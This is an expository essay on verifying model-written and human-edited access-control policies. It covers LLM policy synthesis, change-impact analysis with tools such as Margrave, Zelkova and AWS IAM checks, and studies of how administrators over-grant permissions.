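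GPT-4 wrote 100 policies from lists of 35 to 180 individual requests, and on average its policies classified 83.82% of the listed requests correctly. This score means little. The lists contained 30 to 150 allowed requests and only 5 to 20 denied ones, and on a list with 90 allowed and 12 denied, a policy that allowed everything would score 88%. A simple program could score 100% by writing a separate rule for each allowed request, but its policy would probably be useless for the next file someone added, because a list of examples doesn't specify how to treat anything outside it.

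GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones do better, at least on simple policies. *Reparo* (2026) tested models including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which wrote policies from evidence in code repositories. After a round of repairs, nearly all the policies were valid. Their decisions matched the expected ones on 98.2–99.6% of test requests in the policy language OpenFGA, 82.0–86.5% in Cedar and 76.3–80.2% in Rego. Most of the OpenFGA tests depended on at most one condition, while more than a third of the Cedar and Rego tests depended on six or more. The languages differ in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that combining conditions remains difficult. Even perfect agreement on the tests would not show how a policy handles other requests.

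### The Verifiable Synthesis Paradox

Vatsa, Hall and Eiers draw a general conclusion from their round-trip experiment, which they call the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An administrator's specification is either complete and unambiguous, or it is ambiguous.
2. If it is complete and unambiguous, existing tools can compile it directly into a policy, so a language model is unnecessary.
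3. If it is ambiguous, there is no ground truth against which to verify the model's interpretation.
4. A language model is therefore either unnecessary or impossible to verify, and nobody can rely on it to write correct policies.

Suppose the musician specifies that the public may read every file whose path starts with mp3s/A1/ and ends in .mp3, and no other files. This rule determines whether the public may read any given file. If the musician instead asks a model to "put my album online", the model has to decide whether to include the cover picture and the unreleased demo, and the request provides no way to check that decision.

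The problem with the claim about complete specifications is that a specification can be clear to a person without being in a form that software can compile. The musician's detailed instruction is unambiguous English, but a policy compiler doesn't accept English. In the round-trip experiment, the researchers considered the models' explanations complete and unambiguous, yet they still used a model to turn them into policies. Translating clear prose into formal rules takes expertise that many administrators lack.

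*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) uses a model only for this translation. The model fills in a template from each sentence of a written policy, and a compiler with fixed rules builds the formal policy from the template. The results were faithful to their sentences in 95.7% of 714 cases, although only 30–64% matched the dataset's annotation exactly. Much of the gap is probably because a sentence can have several acceptable formal versions. Translation errors can still be serious. In the paper's example, a sentence lets someone see a patient's medical identifier, but the rule opens the patient's whole record.

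Vatsa and Eiers also helped build *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a system that breaks written requirements into small conditions for review before a model writes the policy. The conditions are written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language, and the system checks the finished policy against them. On 200 tasks, its policy was equivalent to an independently prepared reference in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. The benchmark tasks came with a verification plan, so the result shows that a model is more reliable when it has good conditions to meet, but it doesn't show that administrators would produce or approve the right conditions.

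The Paradox makes a stronger argument about ambiguity. Better models could eliminate translation errors, but they could not determine which folder an administrator meant if the administrator never said.

### Asking the administrator

A model can ask the user to clarify an ambiguous request. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, agrees that only the user can say whether a specification is right, but points out that users can judge examples without writing a full specification. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds an input on which they behave differently, and asks the user whether a particular output is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. A model could use the same method to ask the musician whether the public should be able to read mp3s/A1/unreleased/demo.mp3. The answer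 would settle whether the pattern should include subfolders, even if the musician had never thought about whether an asterisk matches a slash.

*LLM-based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation* (Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to network rules, where the first matching rule decides the outcome, so a new rule's position matters. A model writes the new rule, and a separate program finds the existing rules that overlap with it. The program picks the middle one and asks the user about a concrete case whose outcome depends on whether the new rule comes before or after it. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining positions, so a new rule that overlaps with 100 others would need about seven questions.

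Such overlaps are common. In one university's network, 37.7% of 11,088 access control lists contained rules that overlapped and gave opposite instructions. The researchers call their system a toy demonstration, and it could place a rule only at the top or bottom of a list. The order of statements doesn't matter in AWS policies, so the useful questions there would be about how far a pattern or an exception extends.

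Larger cloud configurations leave much more to ask about. In *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis*, Yang, Gruizenga and colleagues (2026) rewrote the descriptions of 300 working AWS configurations as vague requests, such as a complaint that a database was slow in other regions. A model could ask five yes-or-no questions before producing a configuration. When Claude Opus 4.6 chose its own questions, the result had a structural similarity of 53% to the intended configuration. When software compared several candidate designs and based the questions on their differences, the similarity rose to 65%, but the F1 score for exact resources and settings rose only from 26% to 32%.

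Increasing the number of questions from five to 15 raised GPT-4o-mini's F1 for exact resources and settings only from 22% to 27%. These scores cover whole configurations, not just permissions, and some differences from the intended design may be harmless. Still, about 90% of the configurations passed the standard validation tool on the first attempt with every method of questioning, so an administrator couldn't use it to tell a correct interpretation from a wrong one.

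The experiment was also easier than real life in that a language model played the user and answered each question by consulting the intended configuration. A real administrator may not know whether contractors count as developers, or may say yes without thinking through the consequences. In that case, there is no settled answer yet, and someone has to decide.

Another approach is to have a model formalize the same request more than once and compare the results. Agreement can be misleading, because a model often repeats its mistakes. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), Dai, Liu and colleagues found a programming task on which the most common wrong specification appeared eight times in 30 attempts and the correct one five times. They instead had the model write the specification in two differently structured formal languages and accepted it only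 if a solver proved the versions equivalent. This increased the proportion of accepted specifications that were correct by 42.9% over the best alternative on one set of programming tasks and by 12.0% on the other. A difference between the two versions can reveal an ambiguity worth asking about, but equivalent versions may still share a misreading of what the user wanted. The researchers acknowledge that only the user knows the intended meaning.

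### Checking part of the answer

The Paradox also treats verification as all or nothing. Even with an ambiguous specification, a checker can often prove that a policy is wrong, though not that it is exactly right. The musician who wants to put an album online presumably doesn't want to publish tax records. A checker can test whether the policy keeps every file in the tax folder private without knowing what the musician wants to do with the demo.

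Some checks need only the wording of the request. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) describes a guardrail that looks for phrases such as "their own records" and catches generated policies that lack an ownership condition. An ordinary program runs the check, so it doesn't depend on the model detecting its own omission.

*CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) repairs faulty AWS policies using lists of requests as a partial specification. A solver checks the policy against requests it must allow and requests it must deny. If any request gets the wrong result, the system identifies the cause, which may be an allow statement that is too broad, a deny statement that blocks too much, or a missing allow statement. A language model receives this diagnosis and proposes a new policy, which the solver then checks. This repeats until every request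 gets the right result or the system reaches its limit on attempts. On 282 faulty policies from an AWS help forum, prompts that included the diagnosis led to better repairs than prompts with only the policy and the requests.

The guarantee covers only what is on the list. If the musician's list required only that the two album folders be open and the tax folder closed, a repair that also published private letters would pass. The researchers generated their test requests from the faulty policies themselves, but an administrator would have to think of the important denials. A rule about a whole folder would catch more than individual requests do, but it would still miss dangers that nobody had written down.

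AutoCedar uses a fuller set of checks, but its results suggest that a policy can satisfy the verification plan and still differ from the benchmark's intended policy. The system reached a policy on all 221 benchmark tasks, yet in 22 of the 200 tasks with a reference policy, its policy was not equivalent to the reference.

These partial methods suggest that model-written policies can be partly verified, but a model's interpretation still can't be the standard it is checked against. Someone other than the model has to supply that standard by answering questions, stating prohibitions or reviewing a specification, and any case they don't cover remains unverified.

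A draft can also be useful before anyone has verified it. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers accept that administrators struggle to check policies they wrote by hand, so the need for verification is not unique to policies written by a model. An administrator who would have spent an afternoon learning how NotResource works may save time by starting from a draft that uses it. The saving disappears if working out what the draft allows takes just as long, or if the administrator skips that step because the explanation sounds convincing. For this reason, the researchers built PolicySummarizer, which describes in readable form the requests a policy allows and helped participants in their user study review policy changes.

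## What it means to widen access, and how a solver detects it

An administrator who edits a policy can usually compare the result with the policy already in force. Software can often work out which requests the edit would newly allow, even if nobody wrote down what the existing policy was for.

Let Allow(P) be the set of requests that policy P allows. A change from an old policy to a new one widens access if at least one request q satisfies

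q ∈ Allow(new) and q ∉ Allow(old).

A new policy widens access if the set of newly allowed requests, Allow(new) \ Allow(old), is not empty. The newly denied requests are Allow(old) \ Allow(new). Each set may or may not be empty, so a comparison has four possible outcomes. The outcome names below come from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, which describes a toolkit for comparing policies written in Amazon's Cedar language.

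| Newly allowed requests | Newly denied requests | The new policy is |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Equivalent |
| Some | None | More permissive |
| None | Some | Less permissive |
| Some | Some | Incomparable |

Access widens in the second and fourth rows. The fourth is easy to overlook because the change also takes access away.

The invented company can illustrate all four outcomes. Suppose it has three roles (analyst, finance and contractor), two actions (read and edit) and two kinds of file in the sales folder (sales figures and supplier contracts). If everyone has exactly one role, there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of request. The policy keeps its two earlier rules and gains a third:

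1. Analysts may read everything in the sales folder, including contracts.
2. Nobody outside finance may do anything with contracts.
3. Finance employees may read and edit everything in the sales folder.

The two allow rules match six kinds of request, two from analysts and four from finance. The deny rule matches four, because it bars analysts and contractors from reading or editing contracts. An analyst's request to read a contract matches both an allow rule and the deny rule, so the policy allows 6 − 1 = 5 kinds of request.

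| Change | Kinds allowed afterwards | Newly allowed | Newly denied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split rule 3 into a reading rule and an editing rule | 5 | 0 | 0 | Equivalent |
| Make rule 2 apply only to contractors | 6 | 1 | 0 | More permissive |
| Limit rule 3 to reading | 3 | 0 | 2 | Less permissive |
| Limit rule 2 to contractors and rule 3 to reading | 4 | 1 | 2 | Incomparable |

The last change reduces the number of permissions from five to four, yet it lets every analyst read every contract. Someone who only counted permissions would think it tightened the policy. The count is also a poor measure of the harm, since the one new kind of request covers 300 analysts and 2,000 contracts.

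Vatsa and colleagues used a solver to compare 546 pairs of AWS policies, each an original and a deliberately altered copy. The altered copy was more permissive in 302 pairs, less permissive in 48 and equivalent in 126. In another 44 the two policies were incomparable, meaning the copy allowed some requests that the original denied and denied some that it allowed. The solver timed out on the other 26. The incomparable copies made up about one in eight of those that widened access, and a reviewer who looked only for the verdict "more permissive" would miss them. Because the alterations were artificial, these figures don't show how often administrators widen access by accident.

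### Why reading the edit can mislead

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives an example from an online shop. The policy allows a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. An edit then adds a condition to the "unless" clause, which now blocks the discount only if the order also has more than 200 items.

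The new policy has more conditions, so it looks stricter. But the extra condition makes the exception apply to fewer orders, and more orders therefore get the discount. Let n be the number of items, and let L mean that the order includes a limited-edition product:

old policy: n ≥ 50 and not L

new policy: n ≥ 50 and not (L and n > 200)

newly allowed: L and 50 ≤ n ≤ 200

An order for 73 limited-edition items falls in the range from 50 to 200. The old policy denied it a discount and the new one allows it. Cedar Analysis reports that the new policy is equivalent for refunds and more permissive for bulk discounts. The administrator can see from this which action to look at, but not the range.

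Under deny-overrides, adding a condition to an allow rule, or to an exception from a deny rule (the musician's list of public files is one such exception), can only reduce access or leave it unchanged. Adding one to a deny rule, or to an exception from an allow rule, can only increase access or leave it unchanged. A reviewer therefore has to know which kind of rule or exception a condition belongs to before judging how it affects access.

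Reorganizing a policy can also change its effect. In another AWS example, a photo-sharing app has one rule that lets people view photos they own, as well as anyone's PNG or JPEG files that aren't private. A developer splits it into three. The first lets owners view their photos, the second lets everyone view PNG and JPEG files, and the third forbids viewing private files. AWS found the new version less permissive, because the third rule also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. A test that checks only for widening would miss this error. Moving the privacy restriction into an "unless" clause on the second rule makes the new policy equivalent to the original.

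Adding a single term to a policy can widen access, even if the term sounds restrictive. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* describes a policy that lets anyone send messages to a queue, provided that the messages come from one named source. A second version adds the prefix "ForAllValues" to that condition. The prefix makes the condition true whenever a request gives no source, so anyone can send a message by leaving the source out.

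### The origin of change-impact analysis

Researchers worked on this problem well before most organizations used cloud services. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) describes a hypothetical company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy, reloads the page and sees that the information is gone. Reloading the page checks only one request, but the edit may have changed the outcomes of many others.

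The tool Margrave compares two versions of a policy and lists the requests whose outcomes differ, along with how each outcome changed. This is called change-impact analysis. Its main advantage is that the administrator doesn't need to state in advance what the policy should achieve.

One test of Margrave used a university's grading policy. Teaching assistants were meant to view and assign internal grades, while only faculty could assign the external grades that students receive. A careless edit gave the assistants the same rights as faculty. Margrave found eight newly allowed combinations: viewing or assigning, for internal or external grades, by an assistant with or without the student role. Four of the eight involved external grades, which the edit should not have affected. After a correction, the only differences concerned assistants and internal grades.

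Someone still has to read the list and recognize the mistakes in it, which is easy with eight entries. Margrave compared two versions of a conference-management system's policy in 2 milliseconds, but the diagram of their differences had 1,133 nodes. Fisler and colleagues provided commands for searching such results, for example to find which roles had gained access, and accepted that the raw output wasn't suitable for ordinary users.

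Margrave treats gains and losses of access as equally important. Newly allowed requests are often more dangerous than newly denied ones, but when an administrator edits a policy to publish something, the mistake to look for is an accidental denial.

### How Zelkova turns a policy into a formula

Margrave uses a yes-or-no variable for each value that a policy mentions, such as a role or an action. That suits a university with a few roles and two kinds of grade. Cloud policies also contain patterns that match an unlimited number of file names. AWS built Zelkova, which Backes and colleagues described in 2018, to handle these patterns.

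Zelkova relies on satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which are programs that decide whether any values can make a logical formula true, including formulas about numbers and text. AWS gives the example of the claim that x + y is always greater than x − y. A solver refutes it with the counterexample x = 5 and y = −1. If y must be positive, the solver proves the claim for all values without trying each one.

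The translation represents a request by variables: p for the principal, a for the action, r for the resource, and others for circumstances such as the network address. Each statement becomes a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the statement matches. Zelkova then combines the statements:

(allow₁ or allow₂ or …) and not (deny₁ or deny₂ or …)

This is the set A \ D from earlier, written as logic. To test whether a change widens access, a solver looks for values that satisfy

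new and not old.

Any values the solver finds describe a newly allowed request. If it proves that no such values exist, the new policy allows nothing that the old one denied.

Backes and colleagues work through two policies for a course folder called cs240. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everyone read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. In slightly simplified form:

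X: a = read and ((p = students and r = exam) or (p = assistants and (r = exam or r = answers)))

Y: a = read and r is in cs240 and not (p = students and r = answers)

X allows three requests, and Y allows all three, so "X and not Y" has no solution. "Y and not X" has many solutions, such as a student reading the class roster or a stranger reading the answers. Replacing X with Y would make the folder public, although Y might look stricter because it is the only policy with a deny rule.

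Much of the difficulty lies in translating patterns exactly. The pattern "ab\*bc" matches text that starts with "ab" and ends with "bc", as long as the two parts don't overlap. The text "abc" doesn't match, because both parts would have to use the same "b". Zelkova adds a condition to exclude such overlaps. It represents network addresses as strings of bits, so it can establish that every address in 11.22.33.0/24 is also in 11.22.0.0/16. The first range has 256 addresses and the second has 65,536, so replacing the first with the second widens access considerably, although the two look similar.

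The general problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Most real policies are much easier than the worst case. On a million randomly chosen questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds each. It runs several solvers at once and uses the first answer. It returns "unknown" if the solvers run out of time or the policy contains something it can't handle.

### Three checks built on Zelkova

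AWS customers can use Zelkova through IAM Access Analyzer, a service that examines permissions. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes three checks that administrators can run before a policy takes effect.

| Check | What the administrator supplies | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|
| CheckNoNewAccess | An existing policy and an updated one | The updated policy allows nothing that the existing one denies |
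| CheckAccessNotGranted | A policy and a list of actions, resources or both | The policy doesn't grant the listed access |
| CheckNoPublicAccess | A resource's policy and the type of resource | The policy doesn't allow public access to that type of resource |

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives an example of the first check. The existing policy lets people start and stop virtual servers that carry their own username as an owner tag. The updated policy lists the same actions but omits the tag condition. CheckNoNewAccess fails the updated policy because people could also stop their colleagues' servers.

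An administrator can compare a new policy with a reference policy instead of one already in use. The reference policy sets an upper limit on what any new policy may allow. A typical one allows nearly everything in one statement and denies the dangerous combinations in another. Backes and colleagues describe a university that wants people to read its computer science department's files only from the university's private network. Its reference policy allows reading from that network and every other kind of action from anywhere. A new policy can exceed this limit only by letting someone read files from outside the network.

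Comparing a new policy with the policy in force tests for any widening of access, while comparing it with a reference policy tests only whether it allows access that the reference forbids. Suppose the invented company's reference policy forbids only contractors to read contracts. Making rule 2 apply only to contractors would pass against the reference policy but fail against the policy in force, because the change would let every analyst read the contracts.

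CheckAccessNotGranted needs no earlier policy. An administrator might list the actions that switch off or delete audit logs, and any policy that grants one of them fails the check. The check analyzes what the policy means, so it finds permissions that a text search would miss. In one of AWS's examples, the sensitive actions include dynamodb:DeleteTable, which deletes a database table. The policy doesn't name that action, but it allows dynamodb:Delete\*, which includes it.

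The result of CheckNoPublicAccess depends on what "public" means. AWS's *CheckNoPublicAccess* page describes the check only as determining whether a policy can grant public access to the specified type of resource. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains the definition AWS uses for a feature that blocks public access. Under that definition, a policy is public if it grants access to anyone outside a small set of trusted parties that it names, such as particular accounts, users or networks.

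A public-access check can catch a mistake that AWS describes, in which someone tries to keep one account out of a storage bucket by writing a rule that allows access to every principal except that account. In the formula, the principal only has to differ from one account number, so almost everyone in the world can get in. Zelkova detects this by comparing the policy with one that represents anonymous access. Such a check would not catch an exposure like the one at Meta, where the people who gained access were the company's own engineers.

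### What a pass or a fail establishes

A pass is more conclusive than a fail. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, a pass means the updated policy allows no new access, while a fail means only that it "might allow new access".

To pass a policy, the analyzer has to rule out every possible newly allowed request. It does this by sending Zelkova increasingly specific queries about what the policy allows. In rare cases it can't fully determine whether a statement grants new access, and AWS designed it to fail the policy when that happens. A failure may therefore reflect either a real new permission or an inconclusive analysis, and AWS doesn't report how often the analysis is inconclusive. The design makes sense for security, since a false alarm leads to a manual review, while a false pass could expose data.

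A pass is reliable only if the policy was translated correctly into a formula. If Zelkova misrepresented some feature of AWS's policy language, the solver would prove a fact about the wrong formula. AWS therefore promises "a high degree of assurance" rather than certainty. The evidence for Cedar is stronger because its developers wrote the translator in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that the formulas match the policies' behavior. AWS says that, as a result, whenever Cedar Analysis reports a violation, at least one request violates the property.

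When an IAM check fails, the response identifies only one responsible statement at a time, so the administrator has to fix it and run the check again to find the next. An example request, such as the order for 73 items, would make the problem much easier to understand, but the documented response has no field for one.

CheckNoNewAccess doesn't distinguish sensible changes from reckless ones, which is probably a bigger practical problem than false alarms. Administrators often change policies to give someone access, and the check should fail every such change when it compares the new policy with the old one. In the case of the analyst who needs one supplier contract, it correctly fails both the narrow exception and the deletion of the rule that protects all the contracts.

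To detect over-granting, the checker also needs to know the purpose of the change. Let N be the set of requests that the purpose requires. The new policy over-grants if

Allow(new) \ (Allow(old) ∪ N)

is not empty. A solver can test this if somebody writes a reference policy that allows exactly Allow(old) ∪ N. For the supplier contract, however, that reference would be the old policy plus the narrow exception, so anyone able to write it has already solved the problem. A looser limit is easier to write and still useful. A reference policy under which this analyst is the only person outside finance who may open any contract would be enough to reject the deletion of the rule, though it would not notice if the analyst gained access to a second contract.

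### Facts outside the policy

The IAM checks use only the policies the administrator supplies. They can't look up, for example, whether an account belongs to a particular organization. Suppose a policy admits every account in a company's AWS organization, and an edit replaces this with a single account number. The edit narrows access if that account belongs to the organization, but widens it if the account is outside. The policy text is the same in both cases, and AWS warns that the checks can't make this comparison.

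Changes to the surrounding data can also widen access while every policy stays the same. If the invented company gives all its contractors the analyst role, they can read the sales figures, but a comparison of the policy before and after would find the two versions equivalent. The same would happen if someone moved the payroll files into the sales folder. The employee in the Meta incident may have changed a group's membership, in which case comparing the policy's rules would not have detected the wider access.

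Another problem is that the outcome of a request often depends on several policies together. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a role called Ace in account 111 that tries to read from a storage bucket in account 222. Ace and the bucket can each have a policy.

| Does the bucket's policy admit account 111? | Does Ace's policy allow reading from the bucket? | Can Ace read from it? |
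|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |

Giving Ace a policy that allows reading therefore lets Ace read the bucket only if the bucket's own policy already allows access from account 111. A check that compares Ace's permissions before and after the change reports new access in either case.

The policies have to be analyzed together, because analyzing each one separately and requiring both to allow the request can miss access. In the last row, the bucket's policy names account 111 but doesn't mention Ace, so an analysis of that policy alone would conclude that Ace can't get in. The analysis has to include the step in which the account passes its access on to Ace. Barnett and colleagues built a tool that does this, using Zelkova for the individual policies. It agreed with AWS's authorization software on all of the roughly 1,500 generated test cases. Testing also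 revealed two situations that AWS's documentation had not fully described, which shows how hard it would be for a person or a language model to predict the policies' combined effect from the manual. In 2025 the tool was available only inside Amazon, where one team used it to check organization-wide restrictions before changing them. The team looked for access that should never exist and for the loss of access that its applications needed.

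### Why nobody can predict every later change

Comparing two policies covers only a single change. An administrator may also want to know whether granting a permission today could lead to unintended access through other people's later decisions. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no single method can answer this question for every system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" represents permissions as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. A fixed set of commands can change the table. For example, one command lets the owner of a file give someone else the right to read it. A command "leaks" a right if it adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it. Leaks are often harmless, since people need to share files. The paper therefore suggests removing trusted people from the table first,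 then asking whether the remaining users could spread the right.

It is easy to check whether one command leaks a right from a given table. But it is undecidable whether any sequence of commands, however long, could do so. This means that no algorithm can give the correct answer for every set of commands and every starting table.

The proof shows that a permission system can imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

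1. Each cell of the tape becomes a user, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that this user holds over itself.
2. Each user owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A further right marks the machine's current position and state.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that removes some rights and adds others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new user.
4. The system leaks the right that represents the machine's final state exactly when the machine reaches that state.

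No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can determine whether an arbitrary permission system will leak a right.

The theorem still allows analysis of a particular system or a restricted class of systems. If commands can't create new users or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, like Zelkova's comparisons. It is also decidable if each command performs only one operation, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems too limited to be realistic. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found an error in the 1976 proof about how difficult that special case is.

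Comparing two AWS policies avoids the problem because neither changes during the comparison. The policy language has no loops and can't create users, so each policy becomes one finite formula. Other researchers have looked for manageable versions of the wider question. In *Specifying and Reasoning about Dynamic Access-Control Policies* (2006), Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi identified several decidable questions about policies whose environment changes. In *Policy Analysis for Administrative Role Based Access Control*, Sasturkar, Yang and colleagues studied organizations where many administrators manage roles and their separate changes can combine in unintended ways.

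The limitation matters most for permissions that let people obtain further permissions. If an updated policy lets a developer edit policies, CheckNoNewAccess reports the editing permission as new access, but it doesn't list everything the developer could access after using it. AWS's example of a reference policy addresses a related risk by forbidding developers to pass certain sensitive roles to other services. Otherwise, a developer could give a powerful role to a server and use the server to do things the developer's own permissions don't allow. Prohibiting a few such actions is much easier than predicting everything people might do with them.

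## How administrators come to grant too much

Over-granting often begins when someone can't open a file they need for work and complains to an administrator, who changes settings until the error stops. If the change also gives 200 other people access, they have no reason to report it. Shen, Shan and Zhou (2023) write in *Multiview* that users "rarely notice or complain about excessive permissions". Administrators who consult a language model do so while looking for something to try, so it is fair to compare its advice with what they do at that point without it.

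Xu and colleagues (2017) collected access-denied problems from administrators' forums and mailing lists for *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of cases at 486. In 38.1% of them, the change that solved the problem also granted too much access. Xu and colleagues traced many of these mistakes to trial and error, and argued that administrators guess partly because the software gives them too little information.

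*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes* (Shen, Shan and Zhou) describes an administrator guessing at why a user of a file server couldn't download a video. The log recorded only "Permission denied". The administrator gave everyone on the machine full rights to the file, then changed its owner, then removed the list that limited who could log in. None of this helped, and two of the three attempts widened access. The real cause was a setting that blocked file names matching a certain pattern.

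The 38.1% describes problems posted on a forum, not permission changes in general. People post when they are stuck, so the sample leaves out easy problems, which raises the figure. It also leaves out administrators who immediately open a folder to everyone and never need to ask, which lowers it. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The figure also counts a fix that grants slightly too much the same as one that removes all protection.

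Forums can make matters worse. For one problem with the Apache web server, the top-voted answer was to turn off its access control completely. Language models learn from such public text, so they have probably seen much bad advice that readers endorsed because it made the error go away.

### What the error message leaves out

If administrators guess because the software gives them too little information, better messages should reduce over-granting. Shen and colleagues first examined five widely used server programs. At the default settings, the programs logged nothing at between 14% and 65% of the places where they refuse a request. Many of the messages they did log left out who made the request, the action or its target. The database system PostgreSQL has 12 kinds of privilege, but its standard permission-denied message names only the table, so the administrator has to guess which privilege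 to grant.

The researchers built SECLOG, a tool that searches a program's source code for permission checks and works out which details the message should include. They sent 114 improved messages to the programs' developers, who accepted 70.

They then tested the messages on 32 professionals, split at random into two groups of 16. Everyone worked on the same six problems, three from PostgreSQL and three from a file server, and only the log messages differed. The group with the original messages granted too much access in 27 of 96 attempts (28%), compared with one attempt in the group with the improved messages.

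In one problem, the user needed the REFERENCES privilege, which allows someone to create a table that links to an existing one. Half of the participants who saw the original messages granted ALL privileges on the existing table, including the right to delete its data. Some had first tried other privileges at random. In interviews afterwards, participants who had granted ALL said they would have granted only REFERENCES if they had seen the improved message.

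This is good evidence that missing information causes over-granting, because the two groups had the same problems and the same training. The improved message also made the narrow fix the quickest one, so the safe choice took administrators no extra time. However, a log can only record the request that the software refused. That is enough when one specific privilege is missing, but not when several changes would solve the problem and the right one depends on what the organization wants.

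### Several fixes for the same error

Multiview, the second tool from the same researchers, is meant for that situation. One problem in its user study concerned graduate admissions. A student volunteer couldn't open this year's applications because only admission officers could open the folder. Each of these changes would let the volunteer in:

| Change | Unneeded access it creates |
|---|---|
| Let the volunteer open this year's folder | None |
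| Add the volunteer to the admission officers' group | The volunteer can also open the officers' other files, including financial records |
| Open this year's folder to all students | Students with no part in admissions can read the applications |

Multiview looks for such alternatives on a copy of the system, in four steps:

1. It turns off the access checks in one component at a time, such as the web server or the file system, and repeats the denied request. This narrows the cause down to particular rules.
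2. It loosens those rules in different ways, by changing which people, objects or actions they cover.
3. It compares the loosened versions and discards any that grant more than a comparable alternative. If neither of two versions ranks below the other, it keeps both.
4. It replays requests with and without each remaining change, and reports whose access would differ.

The last step is change-impact analysis, which Multiview does by replaying requests, whereas Margrave and Zelkova use logic. Trying every request would take far too long. One university department's course websites had 5.05 billion combinations of user, file and action. Multiview skipped the requests that the proposed changes couldn't affect, replayed 18,348, and finished in 29 seconds. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (Zhong, Nguyen and Xu, 2025) also tests the effects of a change directly,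 and reports that the tests caught every effect in experiments with five deployed systems, including Wikipedia.

Multiview proposes several fixes but doesn't choose among them. In one printed report, an employee called Alice can't open an internal page that only administrators may see. The proposed fixes are to make Alice an administrator, admit all sales managers, admit the whole sales department, or admit only Alice. The last option lets in the fewest people, but the company may want every sales manager to see the page, and the existing rules wouldn't show that.

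The user study had 20 participants, 11 of them professionals and nine graduate students. Each worked on five problems based on real cases and received Multiview's report for two or three of them, so every problem had ten attempts with the report and ten without. A security expert judged whether each fix was safe in its setting.

| Problem | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with it |
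|---|---|---|
| A user isn't in the right group for a shared file | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server can't pass through a folder | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| A user isn't in a group that the web server admits | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| A network address is on a blocklist by mistake | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Rules for a restricted page combine in the wrong way | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| All problems | 22 of 50 (44%) | 1 of 50 (2%) |

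In the admissions case (third row), four participants without the report added the volunteer to the officers' group, and two opened the folder to all students. Two others loosened the file permissions, which weren't the cause of the problem.

In the second row, the log showed that a permission was missing somewhere along the path to the file, but not on which folder. Three participants searched for the message online and copied a command that let every user on the machine pass through all the folders involved. Even with a partly informative message, then, an administrator can end up copying a fix from a forum that is far too broad.

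The one insecure fix made with the report came from a participant who added the volunteer to the officers' group after paying little attention to the analysis of what access that would give. Busy administrators will probably skip that analysis too, since someone did so even in a supervised test, but we can't tell from the study how often.

The drop from 44% to 2% is too large to be due to chance, but it probably overstates what the tool would achieve at work. The researchers wrote the scenarios so that participants could easily understand who should have access to what. They also relied on one expert's judgment, and don't say whether that expert knew which participants had the report. When they tried Multiview on 112 real cases, it could diagnose 89. Most of the failures involved software or add-on modules that it didn't support.

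### Who knows what the policy should be

Outside an experiment, the person changing the settings may not know who is supposed to have access. *Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports interviews with 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organizations. It calls those who decided who should have access policy makers, and those who carried out the decisions policy implementers. Policy makers often can't see or change the settings, while implementers can do both but may not know what the settings are for.

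Six of the interviewees described staff changes that should have altered someone's access but that nobody had told them about. Two policy makers regularly received lists of who could open which doors but checked them only once or twice a year, and occasionally found people who shouldn't have been on them.

Most of the interviews were about doors, keys and swipe cards, and only three dealt with file systems. A few times a year, one university administrator received an email from someone who had just seen a person in a room, was unhappy about it, and asked whether that person really had access. An employee who can open the wrong folder is much harder to spot, so excess access to files may last longer than these interviews suggest.

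The interviews also reveal a motive for over-granting that better messages would not remove. Implementers disliked exceptions, and four tried to ban them. A network administrator, called Ralf in the study, gave every project group a shared folder. Occasionally, two members wanted something the rest of the group couldn't see, and Ralf had to make another folder just for them, which he said was becoming "an administrative nightmare". An exception that gives one analyst access to one supplier contract follows least privilege exactly, but somebody has to remember why it exists and when to remove it. Adding the analyst to a group takes one step and leaves no exception to track, so an administrator may choose that change even knowing that it grants broader access.

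A model that always recommends the narrowest exception could give correct advice that people soon stop following. It also tends to be in the same position as the person implementing the policy, since it may see the settings without knowing who should have access.

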